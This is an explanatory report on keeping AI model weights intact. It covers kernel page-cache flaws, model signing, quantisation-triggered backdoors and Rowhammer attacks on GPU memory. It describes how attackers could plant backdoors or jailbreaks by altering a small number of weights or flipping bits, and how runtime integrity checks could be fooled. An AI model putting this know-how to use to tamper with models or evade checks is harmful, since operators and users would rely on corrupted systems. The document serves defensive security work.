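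The kernel doesn't mark the altered page as dirty, so it never writes the change to the file on disk. Every program that reads the cached page still gets the altered version. Theori used this to change a program that runs with administrator rights and gain control of the machine. The change disappears when the kernel discards the page or the machine restarts, but an attacker who has become administrator by then can do lasting damage.

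CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of Theori, with help from Xint Code, the company's AI tool for finding flaws. Lee suspected that the encryption code mishandled cached file pages and gave the tool that hint. According to Im, the scan took about an hour. The flaw had been in the kernel for almost nine years and resulted from three changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each of which was reasonable on its own.

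Sources disagree about the first affected version. Im dates the flaw to the 2017 change but gives no version number. CERT says it was Linux 4.17, released in 2017, but 4.17 came out in 2018. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) names 4.14, which came out in 2017 and so fits Theori's account better. An operator running a kernel between 4.14 and 4.17 should assume it is vulnerable. Theori confirmed the flaw on recent versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE.

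Within a week of Copy Fail's disclosure, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added it to its catalogue of flaws with known attacks, as Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in Linux Kernel*.

### One cache for many containers

Containers on the same machine share a page cache. A second article by Im (2026), also titled *Copy Fail*, explains that when two containers use the same read-only layer, the kernel usually keeps one cached copy of that layer's files for both. This can happen even if the containers belong to different customers and come from images with different names.

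Containers can normally share a file safely because a write gives the container its own copy. Copy Fail changes the shared page without making that copy, so a user in one container can alter a file that another container reads, without any access to the second container or its image. If both containers had a layer with the same open-weight model, the user could change the weights for both.

Sidero Labs' *Exploit Fail* argues that Copy Fail has a reduced impact on Talos Linux, the company's system for running containers, because Talos has no interactive users and lacks the program that Theori's demonstration altered. By default, Talos also keeps customers' containers off the machines that manage the cluster. But according to the Talos security advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026), an unprivileged container could take over the whole machine it ran on. The Talos defaults would also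 be little help to someone serving a model, since an attacker who only wants to change weights doesn't need administrator rights.

Sharing the cache is hard to give up because it saves memory. Im describes how the developers of runc, a program that starts containers, once protected it by running it from a separate copy in memory. They later replaced the copy with a read-only mount so that containers could share the cached pages. Copy Fail made those shared pages vulnerable again. Programs that share one mapped model file to save memory take the same risk.

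### Dirty Frag and the flaws that followed

On 7 May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code that let an ordinary user change cached files even when the code behind Copy Fail is blocked. In *Dirty Frag*, Kim traces the first flaw to January 2017 and the second to June 2023. The first affects most Linux distributions, but exploiting it requires a privilege that Ubuntu sometimes withholds. The second doesn't require that privilege, and Ubuntu loads the vulnerable code by default. At least one of the two worked on every major distribution Kim tested.

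Kim had agreed to wait until 12 May to publish the Dirty Frag flaws, but somebody else published one of them on 7 May, according to the timeline in Rice (2026), *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*. Kim then released the full account before any distribution had a fix, so users had no time to prepare. People who had followed the temporary advice for Copy Fail by turning off a component were still exposed, because Dirty Frag doesn't use that component.

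A third disclosure, *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (James, 2026), came six days later. It relayed a report of a separate flaw in the same networking code that again allowed writes to the cached copies of read-only files. Rice adds that the original fix for Dirty Frag had made this older mistake exploitable. Another flaw, PinTheft, affected few machines because Arch Linux was the only common distribution to include the relevant component by default.

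Rice attributes all of these 2026 flaws to the same pattern, in which kernel code modifies data in place without checking whether the memory is a shared page from a file. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* suggests that reviewers missed the problem because they were looking for cryptographic errors rather than checking where the memory came from. That explanation is plausible, and it gives little reason to think the known flaws are the last.

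### What would happen to a mapped model?

Theori's demonstrations of Copy Fail altered programs, but the flaw can also be used to alter data files. The University of Toronto describes an attack that changes the cached copy of the system's list of user accounts. A model file is in one respect an easier target than a program, because a model usually keeps working after a few of its weights change, while a careless change to a program will probably crash it.

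A four-byte write can change two weights stored in a 2-byte format. The smallest language-model backdoor that Liu and colleagues planted changed 6,144 weights, so an attacker would need at least 3,072 such writes, which a script could easily make.

A running program that has mapped the file normally starts using the altered weights at once, even if its own mapping is read-only. A program that had already copied the weights into its own memory or onto a separate GPU keeps the originals, but it gets the altered weights if it reloads the model while the altered page is in the cache.

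The attacker can use the flaw only on a file they can read, so removing read permission from accounts that don't need the weights helps protect the weights' integrity as well as their confidentiality. But the attacker can still use the flaw on another file to become administrator, and then read or change anything.

### Would fs-verity notice?

fs-verity would probably miss a change of this kind. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel verifies every read "unless the later read can return cached data that was already verified". Copy Fail alters a page that is already in the cache, so the kernel would have no reason to check it again. If it later discarded the page, it would read the original from the disk, and that would pass the check too.

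This is an inference from how fs-verity works, because the documentation doesn't discuss pages that change after the check and Theori's articles don't report a test on a protected file. dm-verity probably has the same limit, since it checks data on its way from the drive. Retrieving the file's fs-verity digest from the kernel wouldn't reveal the change either, because the kernel returns the stored value without reading the pages.

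Ordinary digests may detect the alteration better than some of the warnings imply. An ordinary read returns the cached version of a file, so a program that computed a SHA-256 digest in the usual way on the affected machine should get the wrong value while the altered page was still in the cache. CERT says that the altered data can bypass checksums, and Im lists file-monitoring tools among the controls that don't work. That is true of a tool that examines the drive directly or scans a snapshot of it. A tool would also miss the change if it recomputed digests only for files with a new modification time, or if it ran after the kernel had discarded the altered page.

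Checking a private copy of the weights is most dependable, because later changes to the page cache won't affect that copy. An attacker with administrator access can still alter the copy or disable the check.

### Patches and temporary protections

The permanent fix for each flaw is a corrected kernel. The table lists the main temporary protections for people who can't install one right away.

| Flaw | Affected kernels | Temporary protection |
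|---|---|---|
| Dirty Pipe | From 5.8 until 5.16.11, 5.15.25 or 5.10.102 | None |
| Copy Fail | From 2017 until 6.18.22, 6.19.12 or 7.0 | Disable the *algif_aead* module, or block programs from the kernel's encryption interface |
| Dirty Frag | From January 2017 and June 2023 until the patches of May 2026 | Disable the *esp4*, *esp6* and *rxrpc* modules |
| Fragnesia | Kernels with the original Dirty Frag patch, according to Rice | Same as for Dirty Frag |

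Lifeboat Foundation's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Linux Root Access Bug CVE-2026–31431 to KEV* lists the fixed versions for Copy Fail. For Dirty Pipe, the only remedy Ubuntu's *DirtyPipe* offered was a new kernel and a restart, because the flaw was in code that the whole system needs. Linux distributions often add a fix to an older kernel without adopting the newer version number, so users should check their distribution's advisory rather than rely on the version number alone.

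Xint Code's *Copy Fail* reports that turning off the module behind Copy Fail has no measurable effect on most systems. By contrast, InfoQ warns that the Dirty Frag workaround disables some virtual private networks and the network file system AFS, so an organisation that stores its models on AFS could lose access to them.

Altered pages can remain in memory after the kernel is fixed. InfoQ's advice for Dirty Frag includes clearing the page cache, but the usual Linux command for this doesn't remove pages that a program has mapped. A model server that maps its weights could therefore keep using altered ones. Restarting the machine removes them. Some distributions issue live patches, which fix a running kernel without a restart, and CERT reports that SUSE did so for Copy Fail. A live patch blocks new changes but probably doesn't undo earlier ones, so an operator who suspects an attack should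 still restart.

Stronger separation would limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. A virtual machine has its own kernel and page cache. CERT notes that a user inside one can exploit Copy Fail there but can't use it directly to reach the host or its other virtual machines. Im recommends separating customers who don't trust each other with virtual machines or with gVisor, which puts a second, smaller kernel between a container and the host. An operator who lets AI agents run code on a model server could put the agents in one virtual machine and the weights in another. The two would then share no cached pages, even if both used the same model file.

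## What does a signature on a model prove?

fs-verity and similar protections compare a file with a digest that somebody has approved, and a publisher can supply that approval by signing the model. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account vouched for an exact set of files, and that the files still matched when the user checked them. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, and it does nothing for a program that never checks it.

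The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature stored in its own file beside the model, so it works with any model format.

### From a folder of files to one signature

Suppose a publisher wants to sign a folder with four weight files of 4 GB each, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. Signing and checking take five steps:

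1. The signing tool computes a digest of each file, for example with SHA-256. It can also divide large files into pieces and compute a digest of each piece.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest, which here has seven entries.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. Through the digests, this one signature covers all seven files.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them, such as a certificate, in a single file called a Sigstore bundle.
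5. The user tells the tool whose signature to expect. The tool checks the signature against that identity, computes new digests of the user's files and compares them with the manifest.

If publishers signed each file separately, somebody could combine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign a single manifest that lists every file's digest. Hashing the whole folder as one block of data would also prevent mixing, but any small edit would mean hashing all 16 GB again. With a manifest, a publisher who corrects the chat template only has to hash that file again and sign the updated list.

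### Whose signature counts?

Attackers can sign models too. If Huynh and Hardouin had signed their altered GPT-J-6B with their own key, the signature would have been valid, and verification would have failed only if it checked for EleutherAI's identity. According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*, the standard's software library, verification has no sensible default, so users must configure it themselves. The expected identity should come from a source the attacker doesn't control, which rules out the download page.

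Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, but a thief who copies it can sign altered models until users stop trusting it. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers what it calls keyless signing. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate, valid only long enough to sign one model, that ties the account to a new key. A public log records the signature. There is no long-lived key to steal, but someone who takes over the account can still sign models as the publisher.

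If a rogue insider releases models as if the company had signed them, the log makes the release visible, but somebody at the company has to notice the entry. The log doesn't prevent the release, although Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents it as a way to do so.

Checking the signer's identity also doesn't establish which model the user has. An attacker could substitute an older model from the same publisher that has a genuine signature and a known fault. An operator who needs a particular version should therefore also record its digest. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests computing one root digest from the manifest to identify the whole model.

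### Files that the manifest leaves out

By default, verification fails if any file in the folder has been added, changed or removed. IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models warn users not to add, remove or modify anything before the check. When Red Hat deleted a Granite model's configuration file as a demonstration, verification failed.

There are two exceptions. The publisher can exclude files, such as a README, when signing, and later changes to them go unnoticed. The user can also tell the tool to ignore files that aren't in the manifest, an option listed in Sigstore's *Releases*.

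The second exception is convenient for someone who keeps notes beside a model, but it is safe only if the runtime never reads the extra files. An attacker could add a chat template that the runtime loads instead of the signed one, changing the model's behaviour without touching any signed file. Copying only the listed files into an empty folder and loading the model from there avoids this. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing files not listed in the manifest.

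### Which publishers and hubs use signatures?

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge, but the badge doesn't verify the copy on a user's disk. To check that copy, the user has to download the signature and Nvidia's certificate and run the verification tool. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes similar manual steps for NIM, Nvidia's packaged model services, but users must first find out which version of the model the service downloaded.

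Nvidia signs each model just before publication, so the signature wouldn't reveal a change that an insider made between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. One of Nvidia's examples is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its signature shows that the copy came from Nvidia, not that Meta approved it.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) reported that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended to train. Sigstore described a possible service in which hubs could check signatures on upload and show the result on the model's page. Later that year, the security company HiddenLayer reported that Google, which owns Kaggle, was working on a prototype.

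### How long does a check take?

Checking a signature is quick, but computing the digests means reading the entire model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that SHA-256 can take several minutes for a 100 GB model on a CPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports times of up to 26 seconds for an 8.6 GB model, depending on the hashing method. At the slowest speed, the 16 GB example would take 48 seconds and a 100 GB model about five minutes, which fits the first paper's estimate.

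Spoczynski and Melara also give a lower estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. The time depends heavily on the processor and the hashing method. An operator can also hash several files, or pieces of one file, in parallel on different processor cores, until disk speed becomes the limit.

Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the GPU. Their software, Sentry, loads the model into GPU memory, divides each tensor into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. PyTorch scatters tensors around GPU memory, so one version of Sentry first gathered them into a continuous copy, which used another 8.6 GB of memory for the largest model. A second version looked up each tensor's position and hashed it in place, using only 54 MB extra.

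Hashing in place on the GPU was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU, with the highest figure for the newer SHA3 method. Many CPUs have special instructions that speed up SHA-256, and with that method the gain on the main test GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all of Sentry's versions. The comparison also favours the GPU because the CPU hashed the data sequentially, even though the machine had 64 cores. Splitting the work among them would probably have narrowed the gap.

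Sentry checks the copy that the model will use, and it works even when data goes from the drive to the GPU without passing through main memory. But it runs only on Nvidia GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than 8.6 GB. Sentry's digests cover tensors in GPU memory, so they don't match the file digests in an ordinary OMS manifest, and the publisher has to sign them separately. The tokenizer and chat template also need their own check.

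Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar design that would run on GPUs from several manufacturers. It hashes a model in chunks if the model doesn't fit in GPU memory. They claim that the design cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they report no timings. They also claim that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That can't include moving the data to the GPU, which takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte at the 32 GB per second they give for the connection.

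### A file can change after it passes the check

If a tool verifies a weight file's signature and a loader then opens the file by name, the loader may get a replacement that somebody swapped in between the two steps. The same can happen after an fs-verity check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

The gap can last minutes. If a 100 GB model consists of 20 equal files and the tool hashes them one after another at the speed Gan and Ghodsi measured, it finishes checking the first file nearly five minutes before the last. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking immediately before loading, which shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it.

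Spoczynski and Melara argue that verifying a model on the GPU that runs it removes the gap between verifying the model and loading it. Their sample PyTorch loader doesn't achieve this, because it reads the file, has the GPU hash those bytes and then opens the file again by name to load the model. The sample also marks every file as verified unless the caller supplies the signers' keys.

Operators have three better options.

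| Method | Protects against a replacement file? | Protects against edits to the same file? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and load through the same open file | Yes | No | The loader has to do the check |
| Copy the file into private memory, check the copy and load from it | Yes | Yes | 16 GB of memory for each program |
| Use fs-verity and compare its digest with an approved one | Yes, if the loader checks the file it has opened | Yes, barring kernel flaws | Setup on every server |

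The first method works because an open file stays the same file even if somebody gives its name to another file. It uses no extra memory, but anyone with write access could still edit the file after the check, so the operator also has to make sure nobody else can write to it.

A private copy avoids that problem, but the program has to check the copy before converting it, because the manifest's digests cover the bytes of the original file. This method suits a server that sends its weights to a separate GPU, since the program can free the copy after the transfer. Red Hat reports that the signing library can hash both open files and data in memory, so a loader could use it for either of the first two methods.

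fs-verity makes more sense when many programs map the same file, because they can keep sharing one copy. But its digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest in an OMS manifest, so the operator can't compare the two directly. One solution is to turn on fs-verity first, verify the publisher's signature on the protected file, and then record that file's fs-verity digest. Later loads need only compare the recorded value.

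### A genuine signature on a bad model

A publisher can unknowingly sign a model that has a backdoor from poisoned training data, and the signature will still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

Publishers can add signed claims about a model, such as its score on a safety test. The signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is true. Under the coalition's approach, users decide whom to believe and stop trusting anyone who is found to have made false claims. That may deter established companies, but it is less useful against a new account with no reputation to lose.

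A valid signature doesn't protect a model unless the loader checks it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* points out that the signing tools leave enforcement to the user and introduces a Kubernetes add-on that checks models during deployment. The deployment rule also has to reject unsigned models, or an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature file.

A signature on the original model doesn't cover a converted copy. Quantising a model produces a new file with a different digest, so whoever converts it has to sign the result. A user could check the conversion by repeating it and comparing digests, provided the software gives the same output every time. This would expose a dishonest converter, but an honest conversion sometimes produces a harmful model.

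### When quantisation brings out harmful behaviour

Many different weights round to the same value during quantisation, so two models can behave differently at full precision and become almost identical once quantised. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used this in *Mind the Gap* to make models that behaved well until a third party converted them to GGUF.

The attack targets k-quants, a popular group of GGUF number types that use roughly 2 to 6 bits per weight. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models when the paper appeared. The software that makes k-quant models searches for rounding settings that keep errors small, so an attacker can't easily calculate how far each weight can move without affecting the result. Earlier attacks on simpler rounding methods depended on that calculation, but Egashira and colleagues showed that an estimate was enough.

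The tests covered two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table shows the results for Llama. One set of tests used a separate model prepared for each of five number types, while the other used a single model that had to work for nine types at once.

| Measure | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Quantised, one target type | Quantised, nine target types |
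|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.7–100% | 13.5–20.0% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4–1.7% | 21.7–29.3% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6–0.9% | 48.5–86.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

At full precision, the altered model wrote safer code than the original, so someone might have chosen it because of its results on a security test. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, stayed within about half a point of the original's. After conversion to the most common 4-bit type, the score usually fell by about another point, no more than a user might expect from quantisation.

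In another test, on four small models trained to follow instructions, attempts to bypass the safety training succeeded 0–15% of the time at full precision and 75–94% after 4-bit quantisation. The attack carried over only partly to other conversion methods. One of these, GPTQ, uses sample data to guide the rounding. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's code still became much less secure after GPTQ quantisation, but the model mentioned McDonald's in only 1.1% of its answers, compared with 40.2% with GGUF.

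Everyone who signed such a model after the attacker could be honest. A hub could confirm that the upload matched the attacker's signature, and a volunteer could convert it correctly and sign the result. The unbroken record of signatures would help an investigator trace the harmful model to its source, but it wouldn't protect users. Safety tests therefore need to cover both the original model and the quantised version that people will run.

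Egashira and colleagues also tested adding small random changes to the weights before quantising them, as a defence. This noise can push enough weights across a rounding boundary to disrupt the hidden behaviour. It restored the original level of code security in both models they report on, but the models needed different amounts. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001, while 0.0001 was enough for Llama, and 0.001 began to reduce Llama's general performance. The researchers found these levels by trial and error and had no method for predicting the right one for a new model.

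## What protects weights in GPU memory?

A GPU has its own page tables, which normally stop one program from reading or changing another's weights. They do much less to stop a program from changing its own weights. Since 2025, researchers have used Rowhammer to corrupt weights in the memory of several Nvidia workstation cards. Some researchers also corrupted the page tables, which gave them access to every program's weights on the card. Error correction blocks most of these attacks but not all.

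### Page permissions on the GPU

When a tensor is copied to a separate GPU, the driver sets new page permissions for it, because the host's don't carry over. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia cards. The driver creates page tables for each program, and hardware on the GPU uses them to limit which memory the program's code can access. The program can't edit the tables directly.

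Each page table entry includes a read-only bit, so the hardware can block writes to a page of weights. The driver normally uses 2 MB pages for data on the GPU and doesn't let programs choose the size. The 16 GB example model fills about 7,630 of these pages, each holding just over a million weights. To protect some tensors and leave others writable, a loader would have to keep the two groups on separate pages.

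CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, keeps access flags for GPU addresses. Nvidia's *6.14. Virtual Memory Management* lists functions for reading and setting them. It is unclear whether every driver enforces a read-only setting on the GPU's own memory, so an operator should confirm that a write fails before relying on the setting. PyTorch has no read-only tensors on the GPU either.

CUDA also has a "read mostly" setting, which makes reading faster but doesn't prevent writing. It applies to managed memory, which the driver moves between the main processor and the GPU as needed. According to a CUDA manual page distributed by Ubuntu, each processor that reads the data gets its own read-only copy. If a processor then writes to the data, the write succeeds and the other copies become invalid.

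A true read-only setting would still help against bugs, but hostile code in the same program could probably use the driver to make the page writable again, as it often can in main memory. The setting also wouldn't stop Rowhammer, which changes stored bits without a write that the hardware could block.

### What one flipped bit can do

Rowhammer works because memory chips store bits as electric charge, which can leak from a row when a program keeps accessing its neighbours. An attacker only needs to run code that uses nearby rows, and doesn't need permission to read or write the damaged one. Modern chips are designed to detect this and refresh the rows at risk, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed that defence.

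Float16, a 2-byte number type like bfloat16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The exponent sets the size of the number, and the format stores it with 15 added. A weight of 0.5 therefore has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary:

2<sup>14 − 15</sup> = 0.5

Flipping the first exponent bit changes 01110 to 11110, which is 30:

2<sup>30 − 15</sup> = 32,768

Other flips in the same weight do far less.

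| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of nearly any weight between −1 and 1 multiplies that weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. One such value can overwhelm everything else a layer computes. But most random flips are much less harmful, because only one of a weight's 16 bits is the highest exponent bit.

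*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a discrete GPU. The researchers used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that cloud providers also offer. They found only eight bit flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip), but these could reduce the accuracy of neural networks by up to 80%. The attack was untargeted, meaning that it could ruin a model, but the researchers didn't use it to give one a particular new behaviour.

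Attackers who can choose which bits to flip may need very few. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most 25 chosen flips can make a language model ignore its safety training. An 8-billion-parameter model has 128 billion bits at 16-bit precision. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one flip is enough to plant a backdoor in a neural network.

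Most memory cells don't flip, which makes it hard to corrupt chosen bits of a model. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most productive GPU attack so far, which found about 114,000 vulnerable bits per gigabyte on the A6000, or only about one in 70,000. Any particular bit of a model is therefore very unlikely to be in a vulnerable cell, and an attacker who needs to flip 25 specific bits has to place the weights so that each one lands in such a cell. Corrupting a page table avoids most of this work, because one suitable flip can give the attacker ordinary write access to any weight.

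### Gaining access to every program's memory

Nvidia GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can flip bits in them. Three teams presented attacks on these tables at the same conference in 2026: GPUBreach, GDDRHammer (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and GeForge (Wan, Guo and colleagues).

In each case, an unprivileged program corrupted its own address translation and gained control of its page tables. It could then read and write any part of GPU memory, including other programs' weights. A read-only bit in the victim's page table wouldn't have helped, because the attacker reached the same memory through a different entry.

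| Attack | Cards that had flips | Flips found | IOMMU during the attack on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 34 in six banks, of which 9 were usable | On |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards | 129 per bank on average | Off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 1,171 on the 3060 and 202 on the A6000 | Off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 18,192 to 94,389 in four banks per card | On |

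The flip counts aren't directly comparable, because the teams tested different amounts of memory for different lengths of time. Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running GPUHammer's code on their own A6000. GPUHammer's code found 11 flips in four banks, while their method found 379 in the same banks.

GPUBreach assumes that error correction is off. Finding each usable bit flip took about three hours of testing, but after that the attack took less than 20 seconds. It copied a language model's weights and another program's secret encryption keys, so it breaks confidentiality as well as integrity.

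Lin and colleagues also showed how to ruin a model's output without touching its weights. GPUs run libraries of ready-made code for common calculations, and this code sits in GPU memory beside the weights. They changed a single branch, an instruction that decides which code runs next, in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. Accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. Every digest of the weights would still have matched, whether computed from the file, main memory or the GPU. The change wasn't specific to one model, since many models use the same library.

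### What the IOMMU does and doesn't protect

An attacker could extend any of the four attacks in the table to take over the host machine. An IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, can hinder that takeover. It doesn't protect the GPU's own memory, so it makes little difference to an attacker who only wants the weights stored there.

Disabling the IOMMU makes the GeForge attack easier. The GPUThor paper states that GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host with the IOMMU off, which is a common default on Ubuntu. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) agrees that both attacks need it off. Tom's Hardware reported that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which wrongly implies that disabling it is a defence.

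GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on. The GPU must exchange data with its driver, so the IOMMU lets it reach the driver's buffers in main memory. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), say they corrupted data there that the driver trusts, which exposed bugs in the driver and gave them control of the kernel. Turning on the IOMMU is still worthwhile because it blocks the simpler route.

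### Is HBM memory safer?

The successful attacks so far have all been on Nvidia's Ampere-generation cards with GDDR6 memory. Many large models run on data-centre GPUs, which usually have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. GPUBreach reported in May 2026 that there was no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on Nvidia's server GPUs with HBM.

The GPUThor team later tried its method on one HBM card, an A30 with HBM2, and found no bit flips in the gigabyte it tested. It also found none on several newer Ada-generation cards, and Hu and colleagues found none on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards.

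This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that HBM is safe. The GPUThor researchers designed their method around the defences in Ampere cards with GDDR6, and they say other cards may just need a more sophisticated attack. Researchers had already studied Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in 2023. According to GPUBreach, Nvidia's security notice suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. The main data-centre models in both generations use HBM.

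Early results on GDDR6 were also misleading. In 2025, GPUHammer found the equivalent of 16 flips per gigabyte on an A6000. A little over a year later, GPUThor found about 7,000 times as many on the same type of card. Vulnerability also varies between cards. Among the 16 vulnerable A6000 cards that Hu and colleagues tested, flips per gigabyte ranged from 233 to 4,051, so a test of one card is weak evidence about another.

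Newer memory types, including HBM3 and GDDR7, correct some errors inside the chip. This hides single-bit flips, but researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5, a type of main memory.

### How much does error correction help?

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the GPU notice and sometimes repair damage. Nvidia doesn't publish its method, but the GPUThor researchers inferred that the A6000 adds one byte of check data to every 16 bytes, or eight 2-byte weights. What happens next depends on how many bits flip in one of these groups:

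- **One flip.** The GPU repairs it, and the model continues with the correct weight.
- **Two flips.** The GPU detects the damage but can't repair it. On the cards the researchers tested, it stops every running program and needs a reset.
- **Three flips.** The GPU may mistake the damage for a single flip and "repair" the wrong bit. The model then runs with altered weights, and nobody gets an error.

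Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. It takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card, and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. Hu and colleagues report that GPUs with GDDR6 have it off by default. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out cards with error correction off, and the provider used for GPUThor didn't let customers turn it on.

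Error correction was enough to stop the GPU attacks before GPUThor, because those attacks rarely flipped two bits close together. GPUThor flips so many bits that some fall in the same group of 16 bytes. With error correction on, it caused 94 errors that the A6000 could detect but not repair, and one silent error, in four memory banks.

The attackers used both silent and detected errors to take control of the machine. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU kept running normally. The detected errors were harder to use because they cause the GPU to stop its running programs, but stopping them can take about 10 milliseconds, and the attackers did what they needed in that time. Taking over the host with detected errors required the IOMMU to be off.

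GPUThor concludes that error correction is not a secure defence. Operators shouldn't rely on it alone, but the paper's results show that it helps considerably. Without error correction, Lin and colleagues found 57,247 bit flips in four banks of the A6000, any of which could have changed a weight without warning. They found one silent error when it was on. The complete attack took about a minute without error correction, compared with about four days of preparation with it.

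Those four days also give the operator a chance to notice an attack. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise can be a sign of Rowhammer. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a high count that has stopped rising doesn't necessarily mean the errors have stopped.

Error correction turns many attempts at tampering into crashes, which may still suit an attacker. GPUThor caused about one crash an hour on the A6000. If each reset takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud GPUs found, the downtime is about 5.5 hours a day. The GPU also replaces any row that has an unrepairable error with a spare, but each bank has only eight spare rows. A ninth such error in one bank marks the card as defective, and GPUThor reached that point within 18 hours in the test.

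The researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor in April 2026 and, at Nvidia's request, kept it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice. The more complete remedies they suggest include stronger error correction, better tracking of heavily used rows and integrity checks built into the memory system. These mostly require hardware changes, so they offer little to current A6000 owners.

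### Keeping other people's code off the GPU

These methods only work if the attacker can run code on the same GPU, so giving each customer a separate GPU stops one customer from using Rowhammer on another's weights. It also helps with some other leaks. The GPUThor paper cites research in which attackers recovered data that earlier programs had left in GPU memory, or worked out a model's parameters from tiny differences in timing.

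The main drawback is cost. If the 16 GB example model has a 48 GB card to itself, two-thirds of the memory may be empty. Cloud providers let customers share GPUs to avoid this waste, either by taking turns or by running at the same time. For secret weights on a vulnerable card, the extra cost is probably worth it.

A separate GPU doesn't protect an operator from hostile code on their own machine. GPUBreach and GPUThor work even when only one customer uses the machine, because an ordinary program with access to the GPU can take over the rest of the system. The operator should therefore also limit which accounts and programs can use the card. These limits don't stop hostile code inside the serving program, which needs the GPU and can usually overwrite the weights without Rowhammer.

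### Checking the weights while the model runs

Load-time checks such as Gan and Ghodsi's, which hash the weights on the GPU, can't detect changes that happen later. An operator could repeat the check every minute or so. Reading the weights again is fast. At 3 TB per second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, reading the example model takes:

16 GB ÷ 3,000 GB per second ≈ 0.005 seconds, or about 5 milliseconds

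For a model that uses all its weights for every token, reading them once for a check takes roughly the same memory traffic as one generation step. Computing the digests takes longer. If the whole check took half a second, running it once a minute would use less than 1% of the GPU's time. The program could avoid a noticeable pause by checking about 270 MB every second instead. These are rough estimates, and the actual overhead would depend on the GPU and the hashing method.

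Repeated checks would catch the kind of damage that GPUHammer caused and the changes that Stojaczyk and Tinoco's malicious module made from inside a program. If the program keeps a separate digest for each block of weights, it can reload only the damaged blocks from a trusted copy. But the model could give wrong answers for up to a minute before the check found the problem.

An attacker with full access to GPU memory could defeat the check by restoring the original weights just before it ran, or by changing the hashing code so that it always returned the expected result. Keeping the expected digests in main memory protects them from an attacker who controls only the GPU, but it doesn't protect the hashing code.

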